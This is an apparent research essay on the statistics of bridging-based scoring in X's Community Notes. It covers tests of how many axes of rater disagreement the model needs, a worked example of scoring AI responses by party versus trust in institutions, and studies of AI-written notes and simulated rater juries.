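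A note can fail even when the facts are easy to check, as happened in June 2026. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt. Over the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one notes corrected it, many with links to official results, but X displayed none of them. An outside tracking tool classified nearly all the notes as having enough ratings but not enough consensus.

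DiResta blames party-line disagreement. That is plausible, but she reports only the notes' statuses, not how raters on each side voted. X's public data would allow a closer check. If raters at one end of the axis found the corrections helpful and those at the other didn't, the axis was capturing the dispute. Switching to declared party would then probably not have helped, because a lowest-approval score also rejects a correction that most of one party dislikes. If raters at both ends were split, the problem was something else, perhaps how the notes were written or a division that the axis doesn't capture.

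## Testing whether one axis of disagreement is enough

The Community Notes model places every rater on a single axis because its designers had little data. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second axis on the pilot ratings in 2022, the prediction error on held-out ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, and the results became harder to interpret and reproduce. They kept one axis and expected to add more as the number of contributors grew.

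An extra axis adds one number for every rater and every item. In the pilot, the model would have had to estimate 10,349 new numbers from 124,241 ratings, or 12 ratings for each. With so little data, a model can overfit, meaning that it reproduces accidental patterns in the ratings and predicts other ratings less well. Andreou and Sirivianos used 212.9 million ratings for their 2026 preprint, or about 63 for each number an extra axis would add, so the original reason for stopping at one axis is now much weaker.

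### Comparing ranks on held-out ratings

The rank of a model is the number of axes it has. To choose it, a builder hides some ratings, fits the model at several ranks to the rest, and checks how well each version predicts the hidden ones. The usual measure is the root mean squared error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(u,n)\in H}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2},$$

where H is the set of hidden ratings. The builder hides individual cells of the rating matrix instead of whole rows or columns, because the model can't place a rater who has no visible ratings.

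Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings and fitted models of rank 0 to 3. The rank 0 model has only intercepts, so it predicts each rating from the rater's leniency and the note's general appeal. The last column of the table shows how much of that model's squared error each higher rank removes.

| Rank | Held-out error | Improvement over previous rank | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
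| 0 | 0.3771 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 | 41% |

The second axis improved the predictions about a quarter as much as the first did, and the third barely improved them at all. (The improvements come from unrounded errors, so they can differ from the table's other figures in the last digit.)

The 2022 figures are suspiciously small. Wojcik and colleagues also call them root mean squared errors, but 0.076 is about a quarter of the error that the later study found with far more data. They may not have taken the square root. If so, the errors would be 0.276 and 0.270, and the second axis would have improved predictions by 2% in the pilot, compared with 6% in 2026.

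The table uses 55.7 million ratings rather than the full 212.9 million, because X keeps only its latest data release online and that release had shrunk by July 2026. Andreou and Sirivianos had already compared ranks 0 to 2 on the larger June release, where the errors were 0.3759, 0.2936 and 0.2784. The second axis therefore helped in both releases, but the evidence on a third axis comes only from the smaller one.

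That evidence is also too weak to support a third axis. When the researchers repeated the test with five random choices of hidden ratings, the improvement from the second axis ranged from 0.015 to 0.030. Each test used more than a million hidden ratings, so the choice of which ratings to hide can't explain that range. The fitting process must vary from run to run by far more than 0.0008, the improvement from the third axis in its single run. The rank 2 model also reached the limit of 400 rounds while its error was still falling, so with more rounds it might have matched the rank 3 model.

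The number of training rounds can easily distort the comparison. On the June data, the one-axis model had an error of 0.2936 when training stopped at the best point, but 0.3022 after a fixed 300 rounds. That difference is more than half of the reduction in error from adding a second axis on the same data. A builder should stop training each rank at its own best point. If there are only a few thousand hidden ratings, the builder should use a separate set of them to choose that point.

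Hiding ratings at random also gives the most active raters the most weight in the test, as they have in the fit. Calculating the error for each rater and then averaging across raters would show whether the second axis also improves predictions for occasional raters.

### Why the share of variance proves little

A more familiar way to judge an extra axis is by how much of the variance in the fitted factors lies along it. In the two-axis fit to the June data, the first axis accounted for 57.4% of the variance in the notes' factors and the second for 42.6%, which seems like strong evidence for two axes.

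To check, Andreou and Sirivianos randomly redistributed the rating values (helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful) among all the existing pairs of raters and notes. This destroyed any real pattern of agreement, though every rater still rated the same notes. They then fitted the two-axis model again. Its held-out error was 0.0002 higher than that of a model with no axes, yet the two axes still split the factor variance 50/50.

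Noise has no preferred direction, so a model with two axes fits about equal amounts of it along each, and a model with three axes tends to split it into thirds. On the July data, the three-axis fit divided the variance among its axes as 36%, 33% and 31%, although the third axis barely improved the predictions.

Shuffling takes little compute and is especially useful for a small dataset. A builder can shuffle the ratings 20 times, refit the model each time, and see how much an extra axis appears to help by chance. If it helps no more than that on the real ratings, the extra axis isn't worth keeping.

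### Positions that carry over to new topics

A second axis can improve predictions without describing a viewpoint. It might just reflect a note's topic or how controversial the note is. Andreou and Sirivianos tested these explanations by checking whether raters' positions on some topics predicted their ratings on others.

They used keywords to sort notes into ten topics and removed COVID and Ukraine, the two topics whose notes lay furthest out on the second axis. They fitted the two-axis model to 45.9 million ratings on the other eight topics, then held the raters' positions constant. Next they used half of the ratings on each removed topic to estimate its notes' intercepts and factors, and predicted the other half. For comparison, they repeated the estimation and prediction after randomly shuffling the second-axis positions among the raters.

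| Omitted topic | Error, no axes | Error, one axis | Error, two axes | Gain from second axis | Gain with swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | 0.064 | −0.007 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | 0.070 | −0.006 |

On both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. A topic label couldn't produce this result, because the raters' positions came from ratings on other subjects. A measure of controversy couldn't either, because the model had to predict which raters would like a note, not just whether the note would divide them.

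The separation of topics was imperfect, however. The sorting rules check for election words first, so a COVID note that mentions the president counts as an election note. Such notes stayed in the data that the researchers used to place raters. The test also used the two topics where a second axis was most likely to matter. Notes about immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost entirely along the first axis, so a test on those topics would probably show a much smaller gain.

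The second axis could also carry over from topic to topic for other reasons. It might partly reflect how lenient raters are, or separate people at both political extremes from people in the middle. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, these two traits together account for 9.6% of the variation in second-axis positions. X also groups contributors by country, region or language, and those groups account for 7.1%. None of these traits explains most of the axis, but a builder who pools several countries should check whether a new axis partly reflects differences between those countries.

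### Is the second axis about trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They base both labels mainly on where the topics fall on each axis. The table shows five of the ten topics.

| Topic | Average distance from zero, first axis | Average position, second axis | Notes displayed |
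|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.267 | −0.046 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |

Immigration and elections divide raters strongly on the first axis, as they would if it measured a left-right division. COVID and Ukraine stand out on the second axis. People who disagree about these two subjects often disagree about whether to believe official sources, so a reasonable guess is that the second axis reflects trust in institutions. The 13-country study gives this guess some outside support, since it found that X's single axis partly tracks anti-elite attitudes in some countries.

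But nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions. The keywords are mostly English and cover only 21% of notes. Notes about Israel and Gaza also spread at least as widely along the second axis as along the first, and that conflict isn't an obvious case of trust against distrust. The researchers also cite as support a correlation of 0.358 between people's positions on the second axis and those of the notes they write. This suggests the axis captures something consistent about people, but the same would be true of an axis that had nothing to do with trust.

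The transfer test raises a bigger problem. The transferred axis, the second axis that predicted ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the main fit's institutional-trust axis. If the two were the same axis, raters should have similar positions on both. The transferred axis was just as strongly correlated with the main fit's left-right axis (−0.26, though the signs are arbitrary). If the main fit's two axes are independent, together they account for only about 14% of the variation in the transferred axis.

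Some of the mismatch may be technical. The transfer fit used fewer ratings, and its two axes were nearly equal in strength, so small changes in the data could rotate them. The main fit is much more stable: resampling its notes 400 times typically moved the first axis by only 0.14 degrees. This stability doesn't show that the axis is labeled correctly, though. The evidence shows that raters differ in at least two ways that carry over between topics, but not what the second one is.

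Research on the European Parliament shows why outside measures are needed. *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament* (Hix, Noury and Roland, 2005) analysed more than 12,000 votes from 1979 to 2001, found two axes, and compared members' positions on them with independent measures of their national parties' policies. The main axis was left against right. The weaker second axis looked like support for or opposition to European integration, but it also reflected whether a member's party was in government in the EU's other institutions. Someone who had only read the bills could easily have missed the link to government. A rating platform could do the equivalent by surveying a sample of raters, as for party, but asking about trust in institutions.

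### What a single axis leaves out

X rarely displays notes that divide people along the second axis, whatever that axis represents. Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the first axis and sorted them by the size of their second factor. The table compares the 20% of these notes with the smallest second factors to the 20% with the largest.

| Minimum ratings per note | Displayed, smallest second factors | Displayed, largest second factors |
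|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Part of the gap in the top row arises because notes with large second factors get about half as many ratings, and X rarely displays notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, the gap is smaller but still sixfold.

Andreou and Sirivianos warn that a two-axis model wouldn't get these notes displayed, because the display rule depends on the intercept, and these notes have low intercepts in both models. From the notes with the smallest second factors to those with the largest, the average intercept falls from 0.793 to 0.581 in the one-axis fit and from 0.801 to 0.563 in the two-axis fit. They add that some of the notes may be less helpful.

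Arithmetic explains much of this. If everyone at one end of the second axis finds a note helpful but only 20% at the other end do, the note's intercept would be the midpoint, 0.6, without the penalties. A note that everyone finds helpful would have an intercept of 1. Approval can't exceed 100%, so any note that strongly divides raters must have a lower intercept than one that nearly everyone finds helpful, no matter how many axes the model has.

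The one-axis model does lose information about why approval is low. If both ends of the second axis are equally common on the left and the right, the divisive note has an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of zero in that model, the same as a note that 60% of every group finds helpful. A two-axis model distinguishes them because the divisive note has a second factor of 0.4. The actual notes also look less controversial than they are in the one-axis fit, where their average factor is 0.24, compared with 0.41 for all notes with at least 50 ratings.

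### Agreement on both axes or on either

A builder who adds an axis must also decide how to use it. Let L₁ be an item's lowest approval across the two ends of the first axis, L₂ its lowest approval across the two ends of the second, and t the approval it needs. The possible rules are

$$\text{one axis: } L_1\ge t,\qquad \text{both: } \min(L_1,L_2)\ge t,\qquad \text{either: } \max(L_1,L_2)\ge t.$$

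The "both" rule, which requires agreement on both axes, is stricter than the one-axis rule, because every item that passes it also passes the one-axis rule. The "either" rule, which accepts agreement on either axis, is looser, because every item that passes the one-axis rule also passes it. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open.

The "either" rule is hard to defend if the score is supposed to bridge the left-right divide, because it would accept notes that split left and right as long as they united people across the second axis. X currently displays only 0.45% of such notes with at least 50 ratings.

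The "both" rule might change little on X, because the intercept already excludes most notes that divide raters on the second axis. Among notes that hardly divide raters on the first axis and have at least 100 ratings, suppose the display rate falls steadily from 71.5% to 11.7% as the second factor grows. Rejecting the entire fifth with the largest second factors would then remove only 4% to 10% of the group's displayed notes. The effect could be larger in a system with a lower threshold.

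Even the "both" rule doesn't guarantee support from raters with every combination of positions. With an intercept of 0.7 and a factor of 0.2 on each axis, predicted approval is at least 0.5 at both ends of each axis alone, but only 0.3 for a rater at the unfavourable end of both. A builder who wants to protect these raters must score the combinations directly and recruit enough raters in each.

The builder also has to define the groups at each end of an axis. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the first axis form two clusters, so left and right are fairly natural sides. Positions on the second axis form a single continuous spread, so any boundary there is arbitrary.

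### Strong parties can hide other divisions

Political scientists have long argued over how many axes they need to describe votes, and the number varies between legislatures. One axis usually seems to be enough in the United States, but *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) found that one-axis models of a South Korean assembly with several parties placed two of the parties inconsistently and gave no stable ordering.

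*The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) applied the hidden-cell test to 645 votes in the US Senate and to 2,054 Americans' answers to 28 policy questions. One axis predicted nearly 90% of the hidden Senate votes. It predicted only 69% of the hidden survey answers, compared with 62% for a model with no axes, and adding more axes didn't improve the predictions. Most of what the model missed was particular to each person, so a large remaining error isn't by itself a sign that an axis is missing.

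These results are consistent with the second axis found in Community Notes, because 28 questions about American policy are much less likely to reveal one than millions of notes about wars, vaccines and politics in many countries. The variety of the items also matters. Marble and Tyler point out that the same kind of model can use 30 to 60 axes for film ratings before overfitting becomes harmful. Ratings of AI answers mix political views with tastes in length and tone, so they may need more axes than votes do, and many of those axes will be irrelevant to a bridging score.

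*Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) simulated 3,600 legislatures to see how far strong parties can hide other divisions. Members had independent views on one to 20 issues. When the two parties held similar views, a single axis explained the votes well only if there were few issues. When the parties were far apart on as few as one to four issues, one axis seemed sufficient whether members cared about one issue, seven or 15. The division between the parties accounted for so much of the voting that other disagreements hardly affected how well one axis fit the votes.

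To address this, they analysed each party separately in the US Senate from 1945 to 2010. The Senate as a whole appeared increasingly one-dimensional, but there was no such trend within either party. They compared the patterns by eye instead of using a formal test, so the result is only suggestive.

The same approach works for a rating matrix. After finding the main axis, a builder can repeat the comparison of ranks separately for the raters on each side of it. Andreou and Sirivianos compared ranks only for all raters together, so an axis that seems negligible in their results could still matter a good deal within one side.

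## The same AI responses scored with different sides

Changing how the sides are defined matters to a builder only if it changes which responses pass. The made-up example below shows when that happens. Under every definition, a response passes if the side that likes it least gives it an approval of at least 0.50.

### Four responses, two pairs of sides

Suppose 100 people rate four AI responses. Half are Democrats and half are Republicans. Half trust institutions such as health agencies, and half are sceptical of them. Most Democrats are trusting and most Republicans are sceptical, but 30 people don't fit that pattern. It is still uncertain whether the second axis in Community Notes reflects trust, but the example would work with any two divisions that overlap this much.

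| Response | Trusting Democrats (35) | Sceptical Democrats (15) | Trusting Republicans (15) | Sceptical Republicans (35) | Lowest approval by party | Lowest approval by trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

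Response B might be an answer about vaccines that relies on official health agencies, and C might be an answer about taxes that favours the Democratic position. Among Republicans, B's approval is (15 × 0.90 + 35 × 0.40) / 50 = 0.55, so B passes when the sides are the parties. Among sceptics, its approval is 0.40, so B fails when the sides are the trust camps. For C, the results are reversed. A passes and D fails under both definitions.

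B and C have the same overall approval, 0.65, and each divides raters on only one of the two questions. Only responses like these change places in the ranking when the definition of the sides changes. If nearly all of a chatbot's responses resemble A or D, the choice between these two definitions hardly matters.

The swap also depends on how far the two divisions overlap. If q is the share of Republicans who trust institutions, Republican approval of B is 0.40 + 0.50q, which reaches the pass mark of 0.50 only when q is at least 0.20. In the example q is 0.30, but with 45 trusting Democrats, 5 sceptical Democrats, 5 trusting Republicans and 45 sceptical Republicans, it would be 0.10, and B and C would fail under both definitions. In the original example, B and C would also fail under both definitions if the pass mark were 0.60, and both would pass if it were 0.40.

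### The earlier responses decide which sides the model infers

A builder who infers the sides doesn't choose between party and trust directly. The choice depends on which responses people have already rated.

Suppose the same 100 people have rated 20 earlier responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Each response got 0.90 from one side and 0.40 from the other, which are 0.25 above and below 0.65. Fourteen of the responses divided people by trust and six by party. Within each of these two sets, half the responses were rated higher by one side and half by the other. To keep the calculation simple, assume that everyone rated every response, that all members of a group gave the same rating, and that the model has no penalties.

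Let p be +1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans, and let t be +1 for trusting people and −1 for sceptics. The one-factor model looks for the positions that explain as much of the variation in ratings as possible, and the solution has the form p + bt. Multiplying p by t and adding up over all raters gives 70 − 30 = 40, while p² and t² each add up to 100. The best b therefore satisfies

$$b=\frac{14\,(40+100b)}{6\,(100+40b)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad 3b^2-10b-7=0,$$

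which gives b ≈ 3.93. (The other root belongs to the second axis.) Trusting Democrats are then at 1 + 3.93 = 4.93 and sceptical Democrats at 1 − 3.93 = −2.93. Trusting Republicans are at 2.93 and sceptical Republicans at −4.93. Dividing people at zero separates the trusting from the sceptical, so C passes and B fails.

The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures. The positions are listed in the same order as the groups in the first table, and only their relative sizes matter.

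| Earlier responses | Positions of the four groups | Inferred sides | Responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 on trust, 6 on party | 4.93, −2.93, 2.93, −4.93 | Trusting and sceptical | A, C |
| 12 on trust, 8 on party | 3, −1, 1, −3 | Trusting and sceptical | A, C |
| 10 on trust, 10 on party | 2, 0, 0, −2 | Trusting Democrats and sceptical Republicans | A |
| 8 on trust, 12 on party | 3, 1, −1, −3 | Democrats and Republicans | A, B |
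| 6 on trust, 14 on party | 4.93, 2.93, −2.93, −4.93 | Democrats and Republicans | A, B |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. Replacing four of the 20 earlier responses is enough to change the inferred sides from trust camps to parties. With an even mixture, sceptical Democrats and trusting Republicans sit at zero and belong to neither side. If the builder leaves them out, the score compares only trusting Democrats with sceptical Republicans, who disagree on both questions, and B and C both fail at 0.40.

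Each kind of response influences the inferred sides in proportion to the number of responses times the square of how far they split people. If the 14 trust responses split people by only 0.10 either way, their weight would be 14 × 0.01 = 0.14. The 6 party responses would have a weight of 6 × 0.0625 = 0.375, so the inferred sides would be the parties.

The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected for PARETO show that a few responses might determine an axis. Averaged over the 20 issues, the two answers written from one side's perspective had gaps in approval of 0.26 and 0.28, while the largest gap for the other six was 0.12. The one-sided answers would therefore account for about 80% of the squared gaps, despite being only a quarter of the responses. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because opposite leans on different issues cancel out in the averages. Still, a builder who has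 ratings only of default chatbot answers will have much less political disagreement to infer sides from.

The inferred sides could then reflect differences in taste. Among PARETO participants' comments on default answers they liked, 20% praised the answer for taking a reasoned position and 29% for presenting both sides. If some people consistently prefer firm answers and others prefer balanced ones, scoring a pool with both kinds of answer could separate raters by that preference. General distrust of AI is less of a problem because the rater intercept accounts for it.

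### Why the intercept can't tell B from C

In the example, the Community Notes intercept would be the same for B and C whatever the earlier responses were. The average rater is at zero, midway between the sides, so the matching factors cancel out across raters. Without penalties, this leaves only each response's mean rating.

The factor does distinguish them. In the next table, the raters' positions come from the 20 earlier responses and are scaled so that their squares average 1.

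| Response | Intercept | Factor with 14 on trust, 6 on party | Factor with 10 of each | Factor with 6 on trust, 14 on party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

A builder who requires only an intercept of 0.60 would pass A, B and C every time. Adding a limit of 0.20 on the factor gives the same results as the lowest-approval rule: A and C pass when most earlier responses were about trust, A and B when most were about party, and only A when the mixture is even. With complete ratings, the limit on the factor has to exclude divisive items. X's limit of 0.5 wouldn't exclude any of the four on this scale.

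In a real system, missing ratings and penalties usually make intercepts differ from plain means. But a builder who pays a panel to rate every response will have few missing ratings, so the penalties will have less effect and the intercept will be closer to a plain mean. That builder shouldn't expect the intercept alone to identify bridging responses.

### Signs of the same effect in Community Notes

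Real topics divide raters in different directions. Andreou and Sirivianos fit a model with two axes and found the direction along which each topic's notes spread most. This direction was 2 degrees from the first axis for notes on immigration, elections and guns, 43 degrees for Ukraine and Russia, and 49 degrees for Israel and Gaza. A system that mostly handled questions about foreign wars would probably place the same raters differently from one that mostly handled questions about American elections.

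The transfer test gives a rough idea of how many raters change sides when the model is fitted to different notes. That fit left out COVID, Ukraine and all the notes that the keywords couldn't classify. Raters' positions on its leading axis had a correlation of 0.63 with their positions on the original one. If the positions follow bell curves centred on zero, about 28% of raters would be on different sides in the two fits, which is similar to the 30% in the example who belong to different camps by party and by trust.

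The change in topics may not explain all of this, because the transfer fit was also less stable. Refitting the model several times on same-sized random sets of notes would show how much movement to expect from chance alone.

The most active raters also help to determine the pool. If they are drawn to a particular subject, it will influence everyone's inferred side.

### What the existing data can show

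Testing the example on real AI responses would require a dataset whose participants state their party and rate many of the same responses. PARETO includes participants' issue positions and ideology, but their ratings overlap too little to infer sides. Each participant rated four of 1,600 responses, so two randomly chosen participants have about a 1% chance of having rated any of the same responses.

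Four ratings are also little evidence of which side a person is on. Suppose people vote yes or no on four responses, two favouring each camp, that all divide them by trust as B does. About one rater in seven would be put on the wrong side, even if the builder already knew which way each response leaned. With ten responses favouring each camp, the figure would drop below 1%. PARETO's responses were mostly less divisive than B, so the error would be larger.

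PARETO is better suited to comparing two kinds of declared side. Each type of answer has about 186 ratings per issue. A researcher with the ideology labels could regroup the ratings by self-described ideology and see whether the answer with maximum equal approval changes.

The June 2026 Community Notes data contain about 200 ratings per rater and a median of 37 per note, but they don't include raters' declared party, and most of the items are not AI responses. Polarization Research Lab recorded raters' party but asked them to judge slant rather than say whether they approved.

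Stray and colleagues considered two other well-known collections of feedback on AI before collecting their own data, but neither has the data needed. Community Alignment has no political prompts. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so different people didn't rate the same responses. PRISM also doesn't record participants' positions on the issues.

OvertonBench appears to be the closest dataset. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words, then rated eight models' responses to each question from 1 to 5. Each person therefore gave 24 ratings, and about 60 people rated the same eight responses to each question. Participants also voted on at least ten other people's written opinions, and the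 researchers used those votes to cluster participants as Polis does.

OvertonBench counts a viewpoint as covered if people in its cluster give the response an average rating of at least 4, and a response's score is the share of viewpoints it covers. OvertonBench includes PARETO's question on gun control. PARETO sorts people into two sides on this question, but the votes in OvertonBench produced six clusters. The largest, with about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws, while about 5% held a mixed position that PARETO's two answers can't record.

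Clusters of only a few people make poor sides for a bridging score. The project page for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* lists clusters of 49, 3 and 8 people for a question about carbon emissions. If all three members of the smallest cluster rate a response 5 and one of them changes to 1, the average falls from 5 to 3.67 and the response no longer covers that viewpoint. Grouping people by declared party would give steadier scores, but they would still be uncertain. With 20 people from a party, the margin of error on 50% approval is about 22 percentage points.

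Another limitation is that participants rated how well each response represented their perspective, which can differ from whether they approved of the response. The clusters come from votes on people's opinions, so they don't necessarily predict reactions to AI text. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people with the same viewpoint don't always agree on whether a response represents it.

They also compared seven models' coverage of viewpoints with the models' perceived partisan slant in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. On the political questions, models that covered more viewpoints tended to be seen as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage of the seven but ranked second most slanted on the slant study's leaderboard. This is weak evidence that the choice of sides matters, because with seven models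 a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The two studies also asked people different questions, which could explain the result even if the sides made no difference.

Reanalyzing the dataset could be more informative. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the dataset to test newly trained models, reports that it includes each participant's opinion cluster and other information about them. If that information includes party, a researcher could calculate each response's lowest average rating among the parties and its lowest among the clusters. Since using more groups lowers the minimum by chance, the researcher should first merge the clusters into two sides, or compare them with random groups of the same sizes.

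### Collecting data for a direct comparison

The main requirement is that the same people rate the same responses. Distinguishing a true approval of 0.55 from a pass mark of 0.50 takes about 380 ratings from each side, or 760 in all. PARETO's responses had about 19 ratings each. But if 760 people each rated the same 40 responses, they would produce 30,400 evaluations, close to PARETO's 29,736. Even the two smallest groups in the example, with 15% of raters each, would each have 114 people.

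The drawback is that 40 responses cover far fewer topics than 1,600. The task would also take about two hours at the pace of PARETO's survey, which took about 12 minutes for four responses. Asking only about approval, instead of seven statements and a written comment, would shorten it, and participants could spread the work over several sessions.

Participants should state their party, their trust in institutions and their position on each issue. The researcher could infer the sides from ratings of 20 responses and score the other 20. If the same ratings were used for both, a person's rating of a response would help determine which side that rating counts for.

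Some responses will pass under one definition and fail under the other only because of sampling error. To measure this, the researcher can divide the raters into two random halves, score both by party, and count the responses that pass in one half and fail in the other. If the definition matters, scoring one half by party and the other by inferred sides should produce clearly more of these differences.

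The researcher should also repeat the inference with different sets of earlier responses, for example one mostly about vaccines and another mostly about taxes. If the raters stay on the same sides, the inferred sides probably don't depend much on the topics in each set. If many raters switch sides, a score based on one set may not be valid for a chatbot that answers a different mix of questions.

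## Selecting and training AI-written text by inferred sides

X already uses inferred sides to decide which AI-written Community Notes people see. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that write these notes. Only people rate the notes, and X uses the same factorization to score human and AI writing. It displays an AI-written note only if the note's item intercept is high enough. The intercept measures the approval that isn't explained by rater leniency or by a match between the rater's and the note's factors.

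X also uses the ratings to limit how many notes each program may submit. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the team that runs the system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X scores a program by subtracting the number of its recent "not helpful" notes from the number of "helpful" ones and dividing by all its recent notes, leaving out those with too few ratings to judge. A program that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build programs that write for both ends of X's axis.

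AI programs were soon writing a large share of the notes X displays. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's.

### How AI-written notes fare with human raters

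In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), the think tank R Street examined 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Notes displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Political notes displayed | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Notes rejected as "not helpful" | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Displayed notes as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
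| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

R Street measures quality by the success rate among notes that received a verdict, which leaves out the failures that matter most for bridging. A note that only one side likes usually gets no verdict and stays in "needs more ratings". About 22,500 AI notes had that status, and R Street classes only 7,040 of them as short of ratings. It attributes the rest to a filter that blocks polarized notes. If it has read X's status labels correctly, the filter stopped about half of all AI notes. Counting those as failures would lower the AI success rate from 88.8% to 26%. R Street made this breakdown only for AI writers, so the human rate can't be adjusted in the same way.

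The comparison also doesn't separate the quality of the writing from the choice of posts, because AI programs work from lists of posts that users have flagged. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, reduced this problem by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. However, the human notes usually came first and had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes.

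Li and Bakker therefore analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. They called raters with factors below −0.15 left-leaning and those above 0.15 right-leaning, and estimated how each group rated the two kinds of note on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up their published coefficients gives these averages.

| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
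| Middle | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

AI notes got better average ratings across the political spectrum, as Li and Bakker conclude, but nearly all the gain came from raters on the left and in the middle. The lowest approval in any group rose by about 0.01, probably too little to distinguish from zero, while the gap between left and right grew from 0.03 to 0.11. In a second version of the analysis, which uses each rater's exact factor, AI notes lose their advantage at a factor of about 0.55 and get worse ratings than human notes beyond it.

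The developers tried to avoid this by instructing the AI writer to look for sources from across the political spectrum. Its notes cited Reuters and the BBC much more often than human notes did, and those sources may have appealed less to right-leaning raters. Those raters may also have disliked the label that marks a note as AI-written. The study didn't test either explanation.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had an average intercept of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes, but the difference in how many of each would qualify for display was too small to be conclusive.

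Letting raters revise AI drafts has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its model Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that only 1.8% of these notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The drafts improved with revision, but they had a median of five raters, and a note effectively needs ten to qualify. Among 285 revisions that used a suggestion, the intercept rose less when the suggestion came from someone with a factor beyond ±0.5. People with factors far from zero may be good at judging whether a note appeals to their side but poor at suggesting how to rewrite it.

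### Supernotes and the simulated jury

AI can also predict how raters will judge a draft before anyone sees it. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) tried this with posts where several notes had failed to win enough support. For each post, GPT-4o-mini combined the existing notes into 100 candidate notes, and a second model predicted how a jury of real Community Notes raters would rate each candidate.

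The second model was a neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings. Its inputs were the text of the post and the note, and each rater's intercept and factor from X's own algorithm. For every juror, it produced the probabilities of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", then drew one rating at random according to those probabilities, because always choosing the most likely rating would have produced too many "helpful" votes. The researchers then held the jurors' positions fixed and calculated the note's intercept that best fitted the simulated votes. After removing candidates with opinion, biased language or invented links, they kept the one with the highest intercept.

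On past posts, the jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, nearly twice as often as guessing would.

The human test used 100 posts and 42 American participants. Each participant saw 12 posts, each with the Supernote and the best existing note, unlabeled and in random order. They rated both notes and chose the more helpful one. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time, and its average helpfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the existing note.

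De and colleagues recruited equal numbers of participants who said they were left-leaning and right-leaning, but scored the notes using factors inferred from participants' ratings rather than their declared sides. To place each participant on X's axis, they had everyone also rate ten notes on American politics that had strongly divided Community Notes raters. With the resulting factors, the Supernotes had an average intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

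The intercepts are better evidence of bridging than the 75.2%, which could have come mostly from one side. The researchers had the declared sides, so they could easily have compared the two groups directly as a check.

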